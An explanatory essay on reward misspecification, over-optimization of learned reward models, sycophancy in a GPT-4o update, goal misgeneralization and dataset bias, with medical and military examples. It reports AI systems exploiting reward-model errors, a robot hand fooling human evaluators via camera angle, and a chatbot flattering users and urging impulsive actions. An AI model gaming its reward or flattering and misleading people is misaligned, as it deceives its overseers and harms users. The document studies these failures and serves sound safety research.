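The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it. Its reward model correctly ranked attempts with a folded arm below attempts that reached the target. But in the recordings, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the model gave a small bonus for speed. A spinning arm moves much faster than any arm in the recordings, so the bonus grew large enough to outweigh everything else in the predicted reward.

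Joint speed is a *distractor feature*, an input that does not affect the true reward but may correlate with it. Removing all such inputs greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help the feeding robot. The feeding robot's fault involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, an input the reward model needed.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7 to 60.3 percent in feeding, but only from 4.0 to 10.0 percent in reaching and from 0 to 1.3 percent in scratching. Scratching requires the tool to touch the right spot, move between touches and not press too hard. The reward model received the measurements needed to assess all three but did not combine them correctly. Adding an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched improved performance sharply.

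Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect judges. One sometimes chose the worse attempt, especially when the two were close. Another gave less weight to the early part of each attempt, another skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, and another gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high while the policies became much worse, even with the first judge, who got fewer than 3 percent of the labels wrong. A reward model with 99.5 percent validation accuracy could produce a worse policy than one with 98.5 percent.

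Hiding information from the reward model did more damage. In one feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97.3 percent of the time when the reward model received data on where the food was, and 4.0 percent when it did not. Without these data, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 percent of the time without receiving the food data, so the missing data mattered for defining success but not for performing the task.

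These are small simulations, and the result was different in another task, HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run. There, the learned reward was roughly right once the researchers had collected 7,140 comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, created a similar problem in a grid world where an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the recorded attempts always stop at the goal, still water predicts success as well as reaching the goal does, and a policy trained on the learned reward may stop anywhere. With the standard method, some training runs learned to reward reaching the goal and others learned to reward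 still water. A developer who saw only a good run could easily conclude that the data were adequate.

### Why low error is not enough

In 2024, Fluri and colleagues proved that low error in a reward model does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 comparisons, and in 100 of them one of the attempts puts the spoon behind the patient's head. A reward model that wrongly prefers that attempt each time, but gets every other comparison right, is 99 percent accurate. If it also scores that behaviour above everything else, the best policy under the learned reward does nothing else. Test accuracy weights each behaviour by how often it occurs in the data, but training can make a rare behaviour common.

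An error rate below 1 percent would rule out this failure, since the reward model would have to get some of those 100 comparisons right. But if the behaviour appears in only one comparison in a million, a reward model with 99.999 percent accuracy could still fail this way, and if the behaviour never appears, even perfect accuracy would not rule the failure out. A larger test set from the same source would contain the behaviour at about the same rate, so the same problem would remain.

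The outcome therefore depends on whether the data cover the behaviour that training might produce. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a related result by Zhu and colleagues. A policy trained on the reward that best fits the comparisons can fail, while a policy trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided that the data meet a coverage condition. A pessimistic estimate gives a low score to behaviour that the data cover poorly, so the policy gains nothing by adopting it.

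Christiano and colleagues found the same weakness when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips came from a policy that could barely play, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. Collecting judgements throughout training worked better because people could also judge the behaviour that the reward model had encouraged.

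### The over-optimization curve

Training a policy against a learned reward model can improve the policy at first and later make it worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this reversal happens. This would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels.

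The researchers optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured the change in the policy by its *KL divergence* from the original, which is 0 if nothing has changed. A policy that gives only answers from the top 1 percent of the original model's answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows these curves closely:

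best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both curves the gold score rises at first, then eventually falls because of the β term. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-n sampling gives its highest gold score, 1.0, when the proxy chooses among about 150 answers. By 60,000 answers, the score has fallen to 0.66. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

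Random scoring errors would not usually cause this fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score, so choosing answers with higher proxy scores would not lower it. The fall therefore means that the errors have some other structure, such as high proxy scores for unusual answers that people would dislike.

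Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimize more. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger networks in traffic exploited a wrong proxy that smaller ones did not, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of policy.

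Gao and colleagues found that penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, adding a penalty for leaving the range of the training data made performance worse.

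The gold model is also a reward model and may share faults with its proxies. The curves therefore show how well one reward model approximates another, which may differ from how well either approximates human judgements.

In later research, Aouad and colleagues report that the gold score also rises and then falls under methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues report that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the one before.

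Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain over the original policy is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. If K is much smaller than ln M, the developer is wasting data, and if it is much larger, the policy risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data become less valuable very quickly: going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the limit by only about 41 percent. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, whereas real reward models generalize between similar answers. The formula nevertheless explained between 97 and 99 percent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, where a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied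 the labels.

A developer who watches for a drop in overall performance may still miss a growing failure. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots whose rewards came from models that judge images. As training went on, the robots succeeded at their tasks more often, but one semantic failure also became more common. The reward model's evaluation masked this failure, even though the errors occurred in the cases that training was making more frequent.

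### Deceived and flattered judges

In the cases so far, the human judgements were mostly right, but the reward model learned the wrong thing from them. When the judgements are wrong, a reward model can predict every one of them perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on video. Some hand positions happened to look like grasping, and the human evaluators preferred those clips. The reward model learned from these false positives and rewarded the positions, so training made them more frequent. Nothing suggests that the robot intended to deceive anyone. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

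Testing the reward model on new comparisons would not have exposed the mistake if the same people had judged them from the same camera. They would have been fooled again, and the model would have predicted their judgements correctly. A second camera or the simulator's contact record would have shown whether the hand touched the object.

Judges can also see an answer clearly and still prefer it for the wrong reason. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

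The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Users rate an answer within moments, but bad advice may not cause harm until weeks later.

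A small change in the weights given to different sources of reward can reverse which answer scores best. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With 40 percent of the weight on user ratings, the honest answer scores 0.80 and the flattering one 0.72. At 60 percent, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.78. Neither source of reward has changed, so a developer who checked each one separately would see no difference.

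OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but OpenAI used none that measured sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If flattery raised the ratings during training, it would probably raise them in the trial too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

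This account comes from OpenAI itself, which described it as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not shown how sycophantic the model would have been without the new reward. The ratings are a plausible cause, but how much they contributed is unknown.

### Wrong models of human behaviour

Every method of learning a reward from people assumes something about how their behaviour reflects what they want. The Bradley–Terry formula, for instance, assumes that people choose the better clip more reliably as the difference in reward grows. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward that best explains a person's demonstrations, similarly often assumes that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that better actions are exponentially more likely. People are impatient, overconfident and sometimes clumsy, so these assumptions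 are always somewhat wrong.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, it proves that a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed behaviour while the squared error in the reward's parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value. However, the proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the assumption at exactly the actions recorded in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

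Hong and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, over the situations the person meets. The constant c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which roughly requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. When the condition holds, halving D halves the upper limit on the error, so better models of people lead to safer inferences. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

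Their experiments supported the hopeful result. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a system that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong location for the pad. The error shrank steadily as the researchers moved the assumed behaviour closer to the players' real behaviour.

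Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions still lead to a reward function with the correct optimal policies. Assuming that a person is Boltzmann-rational works as long as they take the best action more often than any other and sometimes take each of the others. Assuming that they act optimally works only if they always do. None of the standard assumptions works if the discount factor γ or the model of how actions change the world is wrong.

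That analysis treated an inferred reward as either right or wrong, so it left open whether a tiny error in γ could produce a large error in the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that it can. On a scale from 0 to 1 that compares how two rewards rank policies, any error in γ, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

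Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where γ is the person's discount factor and Φ is a function of the state. This does not change the person's behaviour, so a system cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward includes the term. Suppose the system assumes that γ is 0.99 when it is really 0.98. The system may include 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in the inferred reward, because this would be harmless if γ were 0.99. But the term equals the harmless 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) plus an extra 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the inferred reward wrongly gives 10 points for every visit to that state. However close the two values of γ are, a large enough Φ can make the error serious.

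Skalse and Abate also criticize how Hong and colleagues measured error, because a small numerical error does not guarantee good behaviour. For example, a tiny reward and its negative have almost the same values but rank policies in opposite orders. Conversely, doubling a reward can change its values a lot without changing how it ranks policies. They also object that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward best fits the data, which is seldom true.

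The two sets of results are compatible because they answer different questions. Skalse and Abate ask what a system can guarantee for every possible reward, while Hong and colleagues limit the error under conditions that exclude many of the bad cases. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the system had to infer only one number, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of a landing pad, so it could not add a misleading potential. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward remains among those allowed. This is feasible for a landing pad, but a chatbot's reward model has to allow a much wider range of rewards because the quality of an answer can't be reduced to one unknown number.

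## How a reward error differs from a biased dataset

Biased data is a common explanation when an AI system misidentifies people. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) argues that this explanation is too vague, because it covers several faults that need different repairs and because some harmful choices have nothing to do with the data.

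In a hypothetical example, a medical researcher trains a system to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the system, and it improves. Her colleague trains a system to judge job applicants from their résumés, using ratings that people gave to earlier applicants, and it seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the new examples have the same skewed ratings.

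### Forms of dataset bias

The heart-attack system had *representation bias*, in which the training examples include too few of some of the cases the system will have to handle. This can happen because the developer sampled the wrong population. Data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston 30 years later. Even a perfect sample may contain too few members of a small group for the system to learn much about them. ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures meant to cover all kinds of natural images. About 45 percent of its pictures come from the United States and only 2.1 percent from India. Classifiers trained on it are much worse at recognizing a bridegroom, for example, when the picture comes from India or Pakistan.

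The hiring system had *measurement bias*. Its labels were a poor measure of what the developer wanted to know, especially for women. Courts in the United States use software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the training data record arrests rather than crimes. Police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, so the same behaviour leads to more arrests there. One such system, COMPAS, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants.

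*Historical bias* can arise even if the sample and the measurements are perfect. A language system trained on a representative collection of text will associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men because those associations appear in the text. This stretches the idea of a biased dataset, since the objection is to the world that the data accurately describe.

Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm. One of them, *learning bias*, comes from choices about the model and its training, including the choice of objective. They note that a classifier trained to minimize a standard measure of error may produce more false positives than its users can accept. A wrong reward function is also a form of learning bias.

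| Fault | Where it lies | Effect of unlimited representative cases | Repair | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative sample | Choice of examples | Removes the fault | Collect the missing cases or reweight the existing ones | Probabilities are wrong for the cases the system meets |
| Skewed labels | Measurement of the answer | None if the labels come from the same process | Measure the answer differently | Predictions match the labels but not an independent measurement |
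| Historical bias | The world the data describe | None | Deliberately over- or under-sample some cases | Predictions are accurate, but using them continues an existing harm |
| Wrong reward | The scoring rule | None | Correct the reward and usually retrain | Proxy reward is high and true reward is low, even if the probabilities are accurate |

The table describes each fault separately. A developer usually starts with the errors and has to work back to the cause, and different causes can produce the same errors.

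### Identical alarms from different faults

With the developer's true penalties, the guard system should call an armed team only when p is above 0.9. With the equal penalties written by mistake, it calls one when p is above 0.5. A biased dataset can have the same effect even if the penalties are right.

Suppose 1 intruder comes to the gate for every 99 harmless visitors, but the training examples contain 9 intruders for every 99 harmless visitors, perhaps because the developer collected them from recordings of break-ins. Both groups in the examples otherwise look like their real counterparts.

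The effect is easiest to calculate in odds, which are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule,

odds that a visitor is an intruder = (intruders ÷ harmless people in the population) × (strength of the evidence)

The strength of the evidence is how much more often intruders look like this visitor than harmless people do. The training examples reflect this ratio accurately but make the prior odds that a visitor is an intruder nine times too large, so the system's estimated odds are always nine times too high. When the system estimates p at 0.9, or odds of 9, the true odds are 1 and the true probability is 0.5. A system with the correct penalties and this dataset therefore calls for the same visitors as a system with sound data and the wrong penalties.

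| True probability | Estimate from biased data | Decision at threshold 0.9 | Estimate from sound data | Decision at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.79 | Let pass | 0.30 | Let pass |
| 0.60 | 0.93 | Call | 0.60 | Call |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | Call | 0.70 | Call |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | Call | 0.95 | Call |

Elkan proved the general rule behind this example. His purpose was practical: many standard learning methods act on a threshold of 0.5, and he wanted to show how to make them act on a different one by changing the training examples. To turn a threshold of p₀ into an effective threshold of p*, the developer multiplies the number of negative examples, here the harmless visitors, by

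[p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀]

A developer whose software always uses 0.5 can get the right threshold of 0.9 by using nine times as many harmless examples. In the biased dataset, p₀ is 0.9 and p* is 0.5, so the formula gives 1/9 as many harmless examples for each intruder, which is the same as nine times as many intruders.

### The calibration test

The two systems raise the same alarms, but only one of them estimates p correctly. Suppose the developer checks 100 visitors who each had a true probability of 0.7 of being an intruder, and finds that about 70 were. The system with the wrong penalties had given them a p of 0.7, so it was calibrated. The system with the biased dataset had given them a p of 0.95, which would be calibrated only if about 95 were intruders.

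If the system's probabilities are accurate, the developer should correct the penalties, not the data. If they are too high by a known factor, the developer may not need new data, because Elkan's formula for a changed base rate (the share of positive cases in the population) can convert each estimate. An estimate of 0.95 then becomes 0.7, and the system can keep its threshold of 0.9.

The test works only on visitors to this gate. Recordings held out from the original dataset would contain the same surplus of intruders as the training examples, so the biased estimates would look calibrated. The developer also needs the system's estimate of p. If a policy outputs only "call" or "let pass", there is no probability to check, and either a reward error or a biased dataset could explain its alarms.

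The two faults can also cancel out. Suppose the penalties are wrongly equal and intruders are *under*-represented ninefold. The estimated odds of an intruder are then nine times too low, so an estimate of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.9, and the system behaves exactly as the developer wants. Correcting only the data would lower the effective threshold to 0.5 and cause many false alarms. Correcting only the penalties would raise it to about 0.99. A developer who tests only the alarms would see the system get worse after either repair, and might well conclude that the repair was a mistake.

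### Conditions for the equivalence

Elkan's proof assumes that only the proportions of the classes change, and that the examples within each class remain typical of it. Much real dataset bias breaks this assumption. Suppose half of the harmless visitors at the gate wear hoods because it often rains there, but only 5 percent of the harmless people in the training data do. The system's estimated odds of a threat will be ten times too high for a hooded visitor and about half what they should be for a bareheaded one. Even with the correct penalties, it would call a team for a hooded visitor whose true probability of being a threat was 0.48, but not for a bareheaded visitor unless that probability was nearly 0.95.

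Penalties that are the same for everyone move the threshold by the same amount for every visitor, so they can't explain a difference between groups with the same true probability. Such a difference is therefore some evidence of a fault in the data. It isn't conclusive, because a reward function can also treat groups differently. For example, it might count only the false alarms that lead to complaints, when some groups complain less than others.

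The theorem also concerns true probabilities, which a real learning method may not follow closely. A decision tree, for example, classifies a case through a series of simple questions about it. Elkan argues that changing the class proportions has little effect on how a standard decision tree grows. Pruning, the later step that removes questions that seem unnecessary, is very sensitive to the proportions. If one class is rare enough, pruning can remove every question, so that the tree puts all cases in the common class. A ninefold surplus of intruders may therefore move the effective threshold by much more or much less than the formula predicts.

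### When actions choose the data

In all these examples, the same visitors arrive whatever the system does. The equivalence no longer holds when the system's actions affect which cases it receives, as they usually do in reinforcement learning.

Suppose the guard system controls a patrol vehicle that can stand at either of two gates, each with 100 visitors a day. Most visitors are clearly harmless, and the software blocks alarms for them. The others are ambiguous, and each has a 0.1 probability of being an intruder. Ambiguous visitors make up 10 percent of the total at the north gate and 60 percent at the south gate. The patrol starts at the north gate, and the developer's reward function gives 1 point for every alarm.

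The patrol can earn 10 points a day at the north gate and 60 at the south gate. Training therefore favours moving south and raising an alarm for every ambiguous visitor. False alarms rise from an average of 9 a day to 54, although p is accurate throughout. Under the true penalties, the daily penalty for false alarms rises from 81 to 486. Letting all the ambiguous visitors pass would incur a daily penalty of 1 at the north gate and 6 at the south gate.

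A biased dataset could produce the same alarms at the north gate as a reward error. If intruders were over-represented a hundredfold, the system would estimate p at about 0.92 for every ambiguous visitor and call each time, even with the correct penalties. But if it could move between gates, it would choose the north gate, while a system with the reward error would choose the south. With the correct penalties, each call still carries an expected penalty of about 0.74, so its expected loss would be 7 points a day at the north gate and 45 at the south, assuming that its reward covers only the visitors it meets.

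The move also changes the patrol's records, raising the share of ambiguous visitors from 10 percent to 60 percent. If the developer later uses these records to train a detector for both gates, the sample will misrepresent the north gate, and the reward error will have created a biased dataset. Someone who examined only the records would find the bias but could easily miss that the reward error caused it.

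Systems trained on fixed labels can cause a similar loop once people act on their predictions. Suresh and Guttag describe factories where the number of recorded mistakes is used to measure the quality of the work. A factory that inspectors visit more often will have more recorded mistakes, which may bring still more inspections. That loop depends on people deciding where to inspect, whereas the reward function drives the patrol's loop directly, and training will lead the patrol to the gate where the error earns the most reward.

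### Health costs and health needs

The best-documented example of a wrong target in a deployed system comes from supervised learning. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that helps US hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from dedicated nurses. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

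Costs are a plausible but imperfect stand-in for health needs. Sicker people generally need and receive more care, but receiving care also depends on whether people can get to a doctor, take time off work, and trust the health system. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. A system that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients, even if, like this one, it does not use race as an input.

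The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk score was at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Many Black patients below the cutoff were sicker than the White patients just above it. They were false negatives because the software underestimated their needs.

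To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A calibration test on costs, the quantity the software predicted, would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median risk score, the following year's costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A test on the quantity the hospital cared about would have shown that the software was miscalibrated.

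Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
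| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models worked reasonably well by ordinary measures, and a developer could have defended any of the labels. But changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

Doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrolment, but this corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent.

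The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted costs reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, with the same patients, inputs and training process.

### Data or objective

The software had no policy and received no reward, so this was not reward misspecification in the strict sense. Researchers disagree about whether the error came from the data or the objective.

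Obermeyer and colleagues place the error in the data. They say that developers "must change the data we feed the algorithm", meaning the labels, and do not need new training procedures. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) likewise treats spending as a faulty measurement of need. The errors in this measurement are systematic, so they do more harm than random errors would. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) also starts from measurement error and warns that a replacement label may have its own bias. It proposes combining several indicators of health instead of relying on any one.

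*No computation without representation* (2020), by contrast, describes the case as a mis-specified objective function. Tal's *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) gives the most detailed argument for this side. Tal defines *target specification bias* as a mismatch between what decision makers want to predict and what the labels record, and argues that it can remain even when the labels are perfectly accurate.

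His main example dates from 1995, when researchers were building systems to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. One system learned from patient records that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The records were correct. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and more of them survived. If hospitals had used the system to decide admissions, it could have sent home patients with asthma, whose survival had depended on being admitted.

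The labels correctly recorded which patients died under the care they received, but the doctors wanted to know which patients would be likely to die if everyone received the same care. No hospital's records contain that information, so more accurate labels would not have helped. A larger sample of hospitals would have shown the same pattern as long as their doctors were equally careful.

The disagreement is partly about words. In supervised learning, the labels are part of the dataset, but they also define success because training rewards agreement with them. Choosing costs as the label is therefore like choosing average speed as the reward for a traffic system. It is more useful to distinguish a label that records the intended quantity badly from one that accurately records a different quantity. If a clerk had entered the wrong costs for Black patients, the error would have been in the data.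 The costs were accurate, so the error resembles a wrong reward. Collecting costs for millions more patients would not have corrected it, whereas changing the label for the same patients removed most of it.

Another reason to put the fault in the objective is that whether the software was wrong depended on what its user wanted, as it does with a reward function. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice, because the program was partly meant to save money. For an insurer who wanted only to forecast spending, the same software, trained on the same data, would not have had this kind of fault.

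Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others. This is plausible because the usual check compares predictions with held-out labels, which record the same wrong quantity as the training labels. A reward model's accuracy in predicting human judgements can hide a bad reward in the same way.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

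In goal misgeneralization, a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

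The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained system still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training and was apparently easier to learn than looking for the coin.

Scoring the new behaviour with the original reward function distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification. The circling boat in CoastRunners earned a high score, so its reward function was at fault. The CoinRun system earned nothing when it ran past the coin, which suggests that the error lay elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong order, the system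 kept following it and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties.

The training levels in CoinRun were also an unrepresentative sample, so this failure overlaps with dataset bias. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, as more varied examples usually do when a dataset is biased. But the gap in the data only made the failure possible. Going to the coin and going to the wall earned the same reward in the original training levels, so which one the system learned depended on tendencies of the model and its training method, which researchers call *inductive biases*.

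Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows an inductive bias. They trained a system to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, although neither the training examples nor the reward favoured colour over shape.

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contain the information needed to identify the right one. Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields for protection, but only apples earned reward. In training, each attempt lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present. In attempts of 200 steps, the system often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. It did this even though it had been rewarded for apples in training and never for shields.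 A system trained on attempts of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved correctly.

In this last case, unlike in CoinRun, the system created the new situation itself by becoming good at destroying monsters. Shah and colleagues found the same in a simulation where a system earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly as fewer were left. While the system was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

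### One problem or several

All these faults can be seen as one problem, in which the training signal (the examples, labels and rewards together) fails to single out the behaviour the developer wants, and the system learns something else that fits the signal. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay on a related distinction in AI safety, acknowledges that both the training rewards and the inductive biases contribute to everything a trained system does. On this view, it makes no sense to ask which of the two caused an error, because they produce it together.

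The test of scoring new behaviour with the original reward can also fail. Suppose the guard system moves from its gate to a hospital entrance, where some people arrive confused, bleeding or in a hurry. The penalties depend on who counts as an intruder, and nobody has decided what that means in a hospital. If the system calls an armed team for a confused patient, one person could blame the reward for not covering the case, and another could blame the system for extending the reward badly. The essay accepts that the distinction becomes unclear when the new situation is very different from training.

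One way to tell a reward error from a biased dataset is to ask how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the error. In the boat race, removing the points for targets would have removed the reason to circle in the lagoon, while more practice with the same points would only have strengthened the habit. In CoinRun, rewarding the agent for reaching the coin or for reaching the wall would have produced the same scores in every training level, so choosing between those rewards could not have helped, but moving the coin in a few levels did. The reward and the training data both shape every action, but changing one may prevent an error when changing the other does nothing, so a developer needs to know which to change. A colleague who added more women to his hiring data lost time because he didn't know this.

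Some errors have more than one cause, and one cause can lead to another. For example, if nearly all the intruders wear hoods in the recordings that people judge, the biased dataset leads to a wrong reward. Better recordings alone would not change a policy already trained on that reward. The developer would also have to collect new judgements, retrain the reward model and then retrain the policy.

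## Misidentified targets in military systems

Armed forces use AI to help find targets, and an error can kill a civilian. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes two risks. A system may mistake civilians for threats. For example, if its training data presented groups of young armed men as the enemy, it may classify men who are hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, as lawful targets. A system may also fail to detect civilians. It may miss people in wheelchairs if its training images included none, or people without phones if it uses phone activity to estimate where civilians are.

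SIPRI leaves out cases where a system fails to identify enemy fighters because these cases pose no humanitarian risk, but a military developer would count them as errors and probably penalize them.

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone activates it, so a false positive can kill directly. A *decision support system* only gives people information or recommendations, so its errors cause harm only if someone acts on them.

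### Sources of bias

Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, trace bias to three sources. Bias in *society* reaches a system mainly through its data. Even an accurate record of past attacks may show more targets in one area simply because security forces watched it more closely. Bias in *data processing and algorithm development* comes from developers' choices, including training objectives, performance metrics, data labelling and algorithm design. Bias in *use* appears after deployment, for example when an army takes a threat detector trained in the countryside into a city.

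A wrong reward function is a wrong training objective, so it is one of the developers' choices. But Blanchard and Bruun illustrate that category mainly with *proxy indicators*, which stand in for something hard to measure directly. In war, this is often whether a person is a fighter, since many fighters wear no uniform. On the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Bruun and Bo give the example of a system that treats using prepaid phone cards as a sign that someone is an enemy, although many migrant workers may use them too.

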